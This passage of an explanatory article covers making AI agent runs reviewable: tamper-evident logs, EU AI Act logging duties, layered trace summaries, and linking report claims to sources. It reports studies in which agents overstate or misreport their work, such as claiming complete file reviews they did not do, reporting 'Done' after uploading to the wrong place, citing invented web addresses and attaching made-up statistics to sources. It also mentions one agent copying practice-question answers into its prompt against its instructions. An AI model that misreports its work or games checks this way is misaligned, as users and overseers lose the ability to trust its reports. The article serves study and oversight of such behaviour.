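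A recorder can also save a hash in place of the content. Halo-record never stores the raw arguments of a call, only their hashes and a redacted summary. If the railway still has the confirmation it sent, an investigator can hash that copy and check whether it matches the trace. But if nobody kept the rules page from s3, its hash can't show what the refund deadline was, and a later copy of the page won't match if even the date in the footer has changed. A replay is also impossible because the model would need the original text.

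Hashes don't hide values that are easy to guess. Someone who wants to know the ticket price can hash all 50,000 amounts from €0.01 to €500.00 and compare each result with the recorded hash, which takes an ordinary computer very little time. Adding a long random value to each item before hashing it prevents this, as long as the operator stores the random values separately and keeps them secret.

With role-based access, the operator keeps the whole trace but limits who can read each part. The user might see their own run, support staff only the names and times of steps, and an incident investigator the full prompts. The investigator loses the least under this approach because the evidence still exists, but it also protects privacy the least because the data can still leak. The operator should therefore record who opens the trace and when. Outsiders still need the operator's permission, which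 is sometimes restricted for reasons unrelated to privacy. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts in the published report. They had to paraphrase other passages, so readers can't check the original wording.

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data deleted. This conflicts with a simple hash chain, because deleting the record of s5 means nobody can recompute h5. The builder can plan for this by computing the chain from hashes of the records, each with its own random value, and keeping the records elsewhere:

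h_i = H(h_(i-1), H(random value_i, record_i))

To delete the content of s5, the operator erases the record and its random value, including every backup of them, but keeps the inner hash. The chain still matches the witness's copy. An investigator can see that a fifth step existed and that somebody deleted its content, but can no longer find out which ticket the agent bought unless the railway's record survives. Whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data is a legal question.

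### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for the systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of these systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in products with existing EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't mention AI agents, so an agent's classification depends on what it does. Help Net Security tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk". That is reasonable for an agent that filters job applications, but one that buys its user a train ticket is unlikely to be high-risk.

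| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or market it under their name | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an online copy of the provision, requires a system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring during use. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For these, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match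 and the people who verified the result. For other systems the article doesn't mention prompts, tool arguments or sources.

Article 12 doesn't require protection against tampering either. A log that someone could have altered unnoticed still has some value as evidence, because an investigator can compare it with a bank's or a railway's records. The Help Net Security article, whose writer is developing a product that signs agent logs, goes too far in arguing that such a log has none.

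Six months is the minimum, and under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the deployers' duties, the period must suit the system's purpose. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions with their own rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents those rules already require. Deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control", which matters for agents that run on a provider's servers because the deployer may hold only part of the trace.

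None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to some Annex I products whose own safety rules give at least equal protection.

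These articles alone do not give users a readable account of what an agent did. Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, but not to show them the log. Help Net Security adds that Article 13 requires instructions for collecting and interpreting the logs, but these are for deployers. A company that rejected a job applicant could meet its logging duties with a file that the applicant never sees and couldn't understand.

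Providers also have no finished European logging standard to follow. The Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it meets the corresponding harmonised standard, a European standard the EU has officially listed for that purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

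Two draft standards cover logging. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* says the international draft sets out common capabilities and requirements, with an information model for logging events. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft refers to the international one and asks providers to use risk management to decide which events to log, so two providers could follow the same standard and still record different events.

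## Arranging the trace in layers, from summary to raw record

Even a complete, unaltered trace can be too long to read. *AgentStepper* (2026), which describes a debugging tool for coding agents, cites average lengths of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run, depending on the agent. The upper figure is as much text as several novels. A user who wants to know whether the ticket is refundable won't read that much, while an investigator who suspects that the agent misread a page needs the page itself. A builder can serve both by arranging the trace in layers, with a short summary at the top and the raw record at the bottom. Readers can then use what designers call drill-down to move from any part of the summary to the steps it covers, and from a step to its raw data.

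### Five layers

| Layer | Question it answers | Content for the travel task |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What did I get, and does anything need my attention? | A train ticket to Munich for €118, refundable until the day before departure |
| Short account | How did the agent get there? | It searched trains and flights, read the fare rules and bought the train ticket |
| Decisions | What did it choose, and what did it reject? | It chose the train over the €95 flight (not refundable) and the €260 flight (over budget) |
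| Steps | What did it do, and in what order? | s1 to s6, with their times |
| Raw inputs and outputs | What exactly did a step receive and return? | The flights listed at s2, the rules page from s3, the arguments of s5 |

Steps and raw data come straight from the recorder. Decisions are the hardest layer to build because they include things the agent did not do. The trace has no booking call for a flight the agent rejected, so the reason has to come from the agent's own text or from someone who compares the search results with the user's conditions. If the agent gives the reason, it may not be the actual reason for the decision.

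Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, summed up the layered approach to displaying large collections visually as "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." He described users filtering a collection down to a few dozen items and then clicking on one to see its details. An operator could likewise filter a 300-step trace to payments and open the one in dispute. Shneiderman also wanted users to see how items relate. In one of his examples, clicking on a medication in a display of medical histories brings up the related prescription and lab test. In an agent's trace, clicking on a purchase could bring up the fare rules and the confirmation.

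A written summary of a trace is riskier than the overviews he had in mind, because whoever writes it chooses what to include and can also make mistakes. A map of a whole country, by contrast, leaves out the streets but still shows the large cities in the right places.

Nielsen's *Progressive Disclosure* traces a related technique to the 1980s, in which an interface first shows only the most important options and reveals the others on request. The classic evidence is a 1984 experiment in which Carroll and Carrithers, two IBM researchers, blocked the advanced functions of a word processor for beginners. They learned to type a letter faster than a control group, which spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the blocking prevented. The experiment supports simple first screens but is weak evidence for layered traces, because the beginners could not open the blocked functions,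 whereas a reader of a trace has to be able to reach everything.

For agents, Nielsen puts the outcome and any action awaiting approval on the first level, and the full list of steps on the second. He advises builders to stop at two levels because he estimates, while admitting he hasn't measured it, that each further level halves users' chances of finding things. Five layers can still fit into two levels. The outcome, short account and decisions of the travel task fit on one screen, and clicking any line could open its steps and raw data side by side.

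Nielsen also says agents should never hide bad news, such as a budget overrun or a dead end. His suggestion to show an answer's uncertainty only on request fits poorly with this. If the agent isn't sure the ticket is refundable, the user needs to know that on the first screen.

### Grouping steps and writing summaries

A builder has to group the steps of a long run before summarising it. The builder can group them by subgoal: s1 and s2 find the options, s3 and s4 check the refund terms, s5 buys the ticket and s6 reports. Readers probably find this the most natural arrangement, but a person or a model has to decide which subgoal each step served, and some steps serve two. If the agent wrote a plan at the start, the harness can use the plan's items as headings, although steps outside the plan won't fit under any of them.

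Grouping by time, such as in blocks of ten minutes, needs only the timestamps, but it can split a subgoal across blocks. Grouping by product collects the steps that contributed to each file, booking or message, which suits a user who opens a document and wants to know where it came from. A program can build these groups from the links in a provenance graph. However, a search that found nothing may not have contributed to any product, so it won't appear in any group unless the builder adds one for leftover steps.

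The summaries can come from a template or a language model. A template is a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills from the trace, such as "Searched flights: 2 results" for s2. It won't produce a made-up number, but it can't explain a page of fare rules. A language model can explain them but may get them wrong. *AgentStepper* uses a model with a separate prompt for each of four message types (requests to the agent's model, the model's responses, tool calls and tool outputs). A builder can also combine the two, with a program supplying counts, prices and dates and a model writing the text around them.

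The summary that takes the least extra work is the report the agent already writes, but such reports are often wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. They also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. For example, one agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests and uploading its changes to the wrong place. Only 3.2% were errors about quantities, such as a report that the number of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 when the agent had added four.

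Users outside that dataset describe similar problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examined failures that users reported, and in 679 cases (10.3%) an agent had misstated what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed the file.

### Linking each sentence to its steps

A separate program or model that summarises the trace can make mistakes too, so every sentence in a summary should link to the steps it covers. A summary of the travel task might look like this:

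```
SENTENCE                                          STEPS
The agent found a refundable train for €118.      s1, s3
It compared three airlines.                       s2
It bought the train ticket.                       s5
```

A user who clicks on the second sentence sees the saved result of s2, which lists two flights from two airlines. The sentence is wrong. The model that wrote it may have counted all three travel options, including the train. The agent still bought the right ticket, but a user who believed the sentence would think the agent had searched more widely than it had.

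A program could have caught this error by counting the airlines in the saved result. It could also flag any sentence that isn't linked to a step and any step that no sentence covers. In this summary, it would flag s4 and s6. Leaving out s6 is harmless, since that step only wrote the report. But without s4, the user doesn't learn that the agent read the airlines' refund terms.

A link only tells the reader where to look. Whoever adds it may choose the wrong step or misread the right one. Sentences about what the agent did not find need more links than others. "No other refundable option cost less than €220" depends on both searches and both sets of fare rules, so a link to s2 alone would make the claim look easier to verify than it is.

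### What summaries leave out

A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens when agents review a folder of files. They ran twelve models on five review tasks, 1,140 times in total, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

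Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their users knew it had gaps. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

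Finding the gaps did not require the agent's cooperation. A program counted a file as opened if a tool's output contained at least one line found only in that file. A builder could run the same count after every review and put the result in the summary, for example "opened 31 of 40 files".

Other omissions are harder to count. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily, on runs that lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All of them had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another saw an agent drop promising hypotheses without visible reasoning.

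The table lists four things that a summary should include, with examples from possible variants of the travel task.

| Often missing | Example | Where a program can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The agent takes "by 14:00" to mean arrival at the station, when the user meant the meeting | In the agent's own text, if anywhere |
| Searches that found nothing | A search for coaches returns an empty list | In results with no entries |
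| Abandoned directions | The agent starts to book the €260 flight and stops when it sees the price | In a booking with no confirmation, or in the agent's text |
| Failed calls | The airline's rules don't load at s4 | In the error field, or in error text within the result |

Showing all of these on the first screen would make the summary as hard to read as the trace. It is reasonable to show only the items that could change what the reader does or believes. If the rules page failed to load once but loaded on a retry, the failure can stay among the steps. If the agent never got the rules, the failure belongs next to the outcome, because claim (c), about the cheapest option, would be unsupported.

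### Atlas: goals, decisions and products

Suh and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington used the interviews to design Atlas, a workspace for reviewing long research runs. Atlas links three levels: the research goal, the agent's decisions, and its products, such as papers it found, hypotheses, experiments and findings.

A tree displays the decisions, with the research goal at the root and a node below it for each turn of the agent's work. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with a reason for each closed direction. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did in that turn, what it produced and how the turn was meant to serve the goal. The products have six separate views: a list, a timeline, clusters by topic, a table, a chart with two axes and a graph of their relationships. A selection carries over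 between views, and readers can move between a product and the turn that produced it.

Suh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher who studies why language models fail on long documents even when they can look up relevant passages. He notices in the cluster view that the agent found few papers on one topic, and sees in the tree that it ruled the topic out as too vaguely defined. He then follows a surprising finding to its experiment, opens the code and sees that the agent counted an answer as correct only if the wording matched exactly, a detail that a summary of the run could easily have left out. So the finding may reflect wording rather than reasoning.

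The decisions in the tree come from the agent. The prompts require it to end certain turns with a block that lists its choice and the alternatives, and at some points they call for two or three deferred options. The runs in the study averaged 22.2 deferred and 6.2 ruled-out options over 15.9 turns. The agent may have listed some of the deferred options only because it was prompted to, without ever seriously considering them.

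In the main study, 14 researchers each submitted two research goals, and the agent completed a run for each goal. Each participant reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. The chat also contained the deferred and ruled-out directions, so participants had the same information about the agent's decisions in both conditions. Their median rating for understanding those decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. For making sense of the products, the medians were 6.0 and 4.0. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace.

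The results were less clear for other measures. Five participants gave both workspaces the same rating for connecting the work to the research goal, and three found it easier to stay oriented in the standard one. The main outcomes are all participants' own ratings, so they don't show that anyone understood a run correctly or found more errors. Runs in the standard workspace were also larger, with an average of 190 products compared with 151 in Atlas, which may have made them more tiring to review.

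Six of the participants then used Atlas for about a week in their own research. One had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. But most of the six stayed in the chat and did not discover the other views on their own. Two looked for the agent's reasons for a decision and found only what it had chosen. Another had trouble getting back to his place in the tree after following a link. Shneiderman had anticipated this problem in 1996, when he complained that most prototypes kept no history of the user's actions.

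### AgentGUI: four views of one run

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps people find facts in a trace. The program, developed at ETH Zürich, shows the same run in four ways. An activity feed visually separates reasoning, tool requests and tool responses. An overview chart shows how long the agent spent on each part of the work. A debug terminal lists every model call with its token count, and a console shows the commands and their output. AgentGUI offers less help than Atlas with rejected options because none of its views is built around decisions.

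Eight participants answered questions about two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the dashboard that came with the agent. In one run the agent trained a program to classify medical images, and in the other it improved a prompt for answering medical questions. Each run had 14 or 15 questions about the agent's activity, its use of time, the files it produced, its commands and its faults. Both interfaces contained these kinds of information, and half the participants started with each interface.

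The participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One low score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The gain in speed was statistically significant for two types of question, those about the use of time (59 seconds faster) and those about files (74 seconds faster). The time questions show why the display matters, because AgentGUI charts how long each part took, while dashboard users had to work this out from the times of individual messages.

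These results measure what people got right, unlike the ratings for Atlas. But Zhao and colleagues describe their sample as small and rather homogeneous, and the quiz included guidance on where to find the relevant information. The guidance made the comparison fairer to an unfamiliar interface, but it also removed much of the work of a real review, where nobody tells the reader what to look for. In one run, the agent had broken its instructions by copying answers to the practice questions into its prompt. A study of prepared questions can't show whether a reader would have noticed this without being asked about it.

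### Timeline, tree or graph

Shneiderman matched displays to the structure of the data, and his distinctions also apply to traces. Events have a start and an end and can overlap, so a timeline works well for questions such as *What had the agent read before it paid?* or *Which step took so long?* It also shows when two agents worked at the same time.

A tree of decisions, like the one in Atlas, can show what else the agent could have bought because it includes the options the agent rejected. A tree of spans looks similar but leaves those options out.

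A reader needs a graph to answer *What does claim (c) rest on?*, because the claim depends on the user's request and four results, and a node in a tree can have only one parent. But graphs can be hard to read. In the Atlas study, one participant used the graph to work out how the products were related, while another, a visualisation researcher, preferred the table because it was easier to interpret.

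Direct evidence for graph views of agent runs is weak. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports a trial in which five people used both a graph viewer and a command-line viewer to search sets of 25 runs. Everyone used the two viewers in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. The tasks also favoured visual search, and some hardly needed a display. One task, for example, was to find a run in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times, which a short program could do.

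Another reason to start with a timeline is that it takes less work, since the harness already saves the times it needs. A decision tree requires the agent to write down its alternatives during the run, and a graph of what supports what requires someone to infer the links. A builder can keep that work manageable by graphing a single claim or purchase when a reader asks about it.

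## Linking each claim in the output to its source

A citation, such as a numbered link after a sentence, lets a user go straight from a claim in an agent's report to its source, without searching a timeline or graph of the whole run. In the travel task, the user could click the link after "refundable until the day before departure" and see the railway's own wording. Agents that write research reports already cite dozens of pages this way, but many of those pages don't support the claims they're cited for.

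### Building the links

The builder first has to split the report into claims, since one sentence can contain several. If the agent writes "The train cost €118, is refundable until the day before departure and was the cheapest option that met your conditions," a single citation at the end wouldn't show which of the three claims the source supports. Each claim must also make sense on its own, so "It was the cheapest" has to become "The €118 train was the cheapest option that met the user's conditions" before anyone can check it.

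Splitting the report also shows which claims have no source. Wallat and colleagues discuss an answer to a question about how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which give the user no new information, and none on "three months", the fact the user asked for.

Each claim needs a link to a passage, not just to a page. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) divides its sources into 100-word passages, partly because people can verify these more easily than whole web pages. The harness can save a passage's wording and its position in the page, and a program can confirm that the wording occurs there. This check catches invented quotations, but not real ones that are misleading out of context. For example, "refundable until the day before departure" may come from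 a paragraph that covers only first-class tickets. A reader should therefore be able to open the whole page from the passage.

That page should be a saved copy of what the agent saw, with its address and the time it was saved. Otherwise, if the user opens the live page a month later and finds a different deadline, they can't tell whether the agent misread the rules or the railway changed them.

Some figures aren't in any source because the agent calculated them. If the report added that the train left €102 of the budget unspent, no page would contain that number. The builder can save the calculation and link each input to its own source:

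```
CLAIM        The train left €102 of the budget unspent.
INPUTS       €220   user's request, spending limit
             €118   d5 (confirmation), total charged
CALCULATION  220 - 118
RESULT       102
```

If the agent calculates by running code, the link should lead to the step that ran it, with the code and its input data. A program can repeat the calculation, but that doesn't show it was the right calculation to do. For example, if the railway charged a separate booking fee, the claim would be false even though the subtraction was correct.

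### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues also defined two measures of citation quality for ALCE, their benchmark of questions that a system must answer with citations. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support a statement.

Let C be the set of passages cited for a statement s, and let φ(P, s) be 1 if the passages P, read together, support s, and 0 if they don't. The scores are then:

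```
recall of s = 1      if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1

precision of c = 1   if the recall of s is 1 and c is not irrelevant

c is irrelevant      if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1
```

All other statements and citations score 0. A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement without it. A redundant source that supports the statement alone still counts as precise, because writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

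In the table below, the confirmation also prints the refund deadline, so claim (b) needs only one citation.

| Claim | Citations | Do they suffice? | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The ticket cost €118 | d5, price | Yes | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| (b) It is refundable until the day before departure | d5, refund terms | Yes | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| (c) It was the cheapest option that met the conditions | d1 (trains), d2 (flights) | No | 0 | 0 of 2 |
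| Whole report | | | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

The citations for claim (c) show the prices but not the refund terms. As in the provenance graph, the claim needs the user's request and all four results from d1 to d4, so the agent would have to cite all five. None of the five supports the claim alone, but the claim would not be fully supported if any were removed, so all five count as precise. Recall would then rise to 3 of 3 and precision to 7 of 7. If the agent also cited a page about the weather in Munich, precision would fall to 7 of 8.

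Both measures have quirks that affect score comparisons. Gao and colleagues split answers by sentence, so a report that put all three claims in one sentence would have a recall of 0 of 1 instead of 2 of 3. They also allowed at most three citations per statement, which is too few for claim (c) unless one passage contains several of the facts. The two citations for claim (c) in the table score zero for precision, even though both are relevant, because partial support doesn't count.

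A precision figure means little without its definition, because the choice of definition can change the result a lot. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) compares ALCE's measures with a revised version. In one set-up, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under the revised one, while its recall hardly changed (23.7% and 26.1%).

### Citing while writing, citing afterwards and removing passages

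An agent can cite its sources as it writes, or a program can search for sources once the text is finished. Gao and colleagues tried both with ChatGPT on questions about Wikipedia articles. When the model was given five passages and told to cite them, citation recall was 73.6% and citation precision was 72.5%. When it answered from memory and a program then added the best match from 100 retrieved passages, both scores were 26.7%. The answers from memory contained 38.3% of the expected facts, close to the 40.4% in the answers written from the passages, so the program must have given many true sentences a citation that didn't support them.

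The comparison is somewhat unfair to adding citations afterwards, because the model that answered from memory hadn't seen the passages and may have included facts that none of them contained. A third version, in which the model searched as it wrote, is closer to how an agent works and had a recall of 58.3%. The models date from 2023, so the differences between the methods are more informative than the scores.

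Another drawback of citing afterwards is that a passage a program finds after the model has written a sentence can't have influenced that sentence. Wallat and colleagues therefore call such citations unfaithful by design, and better search wouldn't fix this. An operator who wants to know where an error came from needs a different method.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, find the influential passages by removing parts of the prompt. The method doesn't test whether those passages support the statement. It has four steps:

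1. Split the sources in the prompt into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and calculate how probable the model now finds the statement it originally wrote. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Fit a formula that predicts this probability from which sentences remained.
4. Use each sentence's weight in the formula as its score.

The formula is a simple sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_d v_d

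Here p is the probability of the statement, b is a constant, d is the number of sentences, v_i is 1 if sentence i remained and 0 if not, and w_i is the score of sentence i. The logarithm turns the probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number of any size, which is easier to model as a sum. The fitting method sets most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98.

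Random removal also helps when two passages contain the same fact, such as the €118 fare. A replay with only one item removed can miss this case. About a quarter of random selections leave out both passages, and the formula then gives each one roughly half of their joint effect.

In the travel task, a high score for the rail rules would suggest that the agent took the refund deadline from them. If no passage scored highly, the deadline probably came from the model's training. If the rules scored highly but didn't support the claim, the agent probably misread them.

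Tracing a single claim by applying 32 removals to a 300,000-token prompt means processing about 5 million tokens, which limits how often an operator can do this. The method also needs the probability the model gives to existing text, which not every provider reveals. It is sensible to have the agent cite sources as it writes and a second program check that each citation supports its claim, with the operator running removal tests only on disputed claims.

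### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Example for claim (b) | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A made-up address on the railway's website | Look for the address in the trace |
| The source is off the subject | A page of station opening hours | Compare the topics |
| The source does not support the claim | The refund terms of a different fare | Compare the claim with the passage |
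| The source supports the claim, but the agent did not use it | The correct rules, cited for a deadline the model knew from training | Change the passage and rerun the step |

Citations looked fairly reliable in early results. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial research agents on 100 tasks written by experts. A language model extracted each statement with its link and judged whether the linked page supported it. The share of supported statements ranged from 78.0% for OpenAI's agent to 90.2% for Perplexity's. Later studies used some of the same tasks but looked at separate kinds of failure.

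### Sources that do not exist

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited web addresses work. They checked addresses in reports that ten models and research agents wrote for DeepResearch Bench, and in three newer models' answers to questions from 32 academic and professional fields. If an address failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted it as a dead link if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not.

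Across the ten systems, 5.4% to 18.5% of the addresses failed to load and 3.0% to 13.3% counted as invented. The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses for these systems, but its counts for the individual systems add up to only 23,269. Of the 168,021 addresses from the three newer models, 8.2% failed to load. The failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had its highest failure rate in healthcare, at 17.4%.

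Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent addresses more often than models that run a simpler search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). The evidence is thin because they tested only two research agents, and Google's, which had the highest rate of all ten systems, supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its addresses, which is lower than the average for the simpler systems.

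The archive is also an imperfect test, because a real page that it never saved counts as invented. This error can inflate the rates that the paper describes as lower bounds. An agent's harness allows a better test because it records which pages the agent opened. A program can flag any cited address missing from the trace, whether or not the page exists.

When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own citations, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were invented, which is more than the 0.6% that failed, even though every invented link should count as failed. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checker but kept proposing addresses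 that it had already flagged, so builders may prefer to have the harness remove flagged links itself.

### Pages that do not support the claim

A working link to a page on the right subject may still not support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports in answer to 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its links, fetched the pages and tested whether the links worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on the subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

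For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the sentences. A user who clicks on a few links and skims the pages could easily trust the report too much.

The method may make the citations look somewhat worse than they are. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the agent may not have meant to cite. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The gap between these scores and the 78% to 90% in DeepResearch Bench therefore doesn't show that citations got worse, especially since the models and questions were also different.

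Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. The table gives the share of sentences that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 42 percentage points, which the paper writes as "42%". Over the same range, the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. GPT-5.4 lost most of its accuracy in two drops, between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, while Opus 4.6 barely changed after 50 calls.

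Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, a user can't assume that a longer search produced better citations, and long runs need the most checking.

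### Correct citations to sources the agent did not use

A citation can pass all the tests so far and still misstate where the claim came from. As the Heath Ledger example showed, Khan and Bhuyan could move a model's citation to an unrelated passage by copying four words of the model's answer into that passage. Wallat and colleagues ran an earlier version of this test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They copied a short cited phrase into another document and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

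Khan and Bhuyan found a problem with the last of these conditions. A model that already cites a document for one statement will normally keep citing it, whether or not words are added to it. When they repeated the experiment, 79% to 90% of the altered passages were still cited somewhere in the answer, but so were 100% of the unaltered ones. Counting only citations for the copied claim gave a rate of 11% to 20%. It's unclear how much this affects the 55%, because Wallat and colleagues describe their count as limited to the original statement.

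The rate for relevant but uncited passages doesn't have this problem, yet it was 57% in the older study and only 3% to 15% in the newer one. The studies used different models, prompts and rules for choosing the words, so neither figure can be applied to a particular agent. In both studies, a model that cited the altered passage may simply have been following an instruction to cite where the words appear, since the passage does contain the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this explanation but did not check by hand how often it was the better one.

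Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan compared their model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. On questions from real users about Wikipedia topics, the agents' citations moved in 12.8% to 14.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the original model. On questions about other web pages, one agent was slightly worse (5.9% compared with 2.9%). The training probably didn't help because the reward didn't depend on the citations. However, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, so it may have missed smaller effects. The agents also couldn't do their own searching, and the results might differ if they could. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their test to the training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the copied words.

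Altering the fact itself tests claim (b) more directly. An operator could change the refund deadline to two days before departure in every saved page that states it, then rerun s6. If the report still gives the deadline as the day before departure, the model didn't take it from the page it cites. If the reported deadline changes too, the model depends on those pages, at least in the rerun.

### Finding where a claim lost its support

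Many research systems consist of several agents that pass text to each other. Search agents summarise web pages, research agents write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. Each time an agent rewrites a claim, it can drop the claim's source.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such losses in three open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. The systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, held the top three places among open-source systems on that benchmark in May 2026. For each sentence in a final report that lacked adequate citations, a language model compared the sentence with the text the orchestrator had received:

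1. If that text doesn't fully support the sentence, the orchestrator invented something.
2. If the text supports it only with the help of uncited passages, the orchestrator relied on material without a source.
3. If cited passages support it but the sentence has no citations, the orchestrator dropped them.
4. If the sentence has some citations but not all that it needs, they are insufficient.
5. If none of these applies, the search moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and repeats the comparison.

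The search ends when it finds an error or reaches an original web page. It uses the pages saved in the trace because a fresh download may fail or return different content, so the system must have kept what each agent received.

Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them. Yet TrajectoryKit scored close to MS-Agent on report quality, so a high rank on the benchmark is weak evidence that a report's claims have sources.

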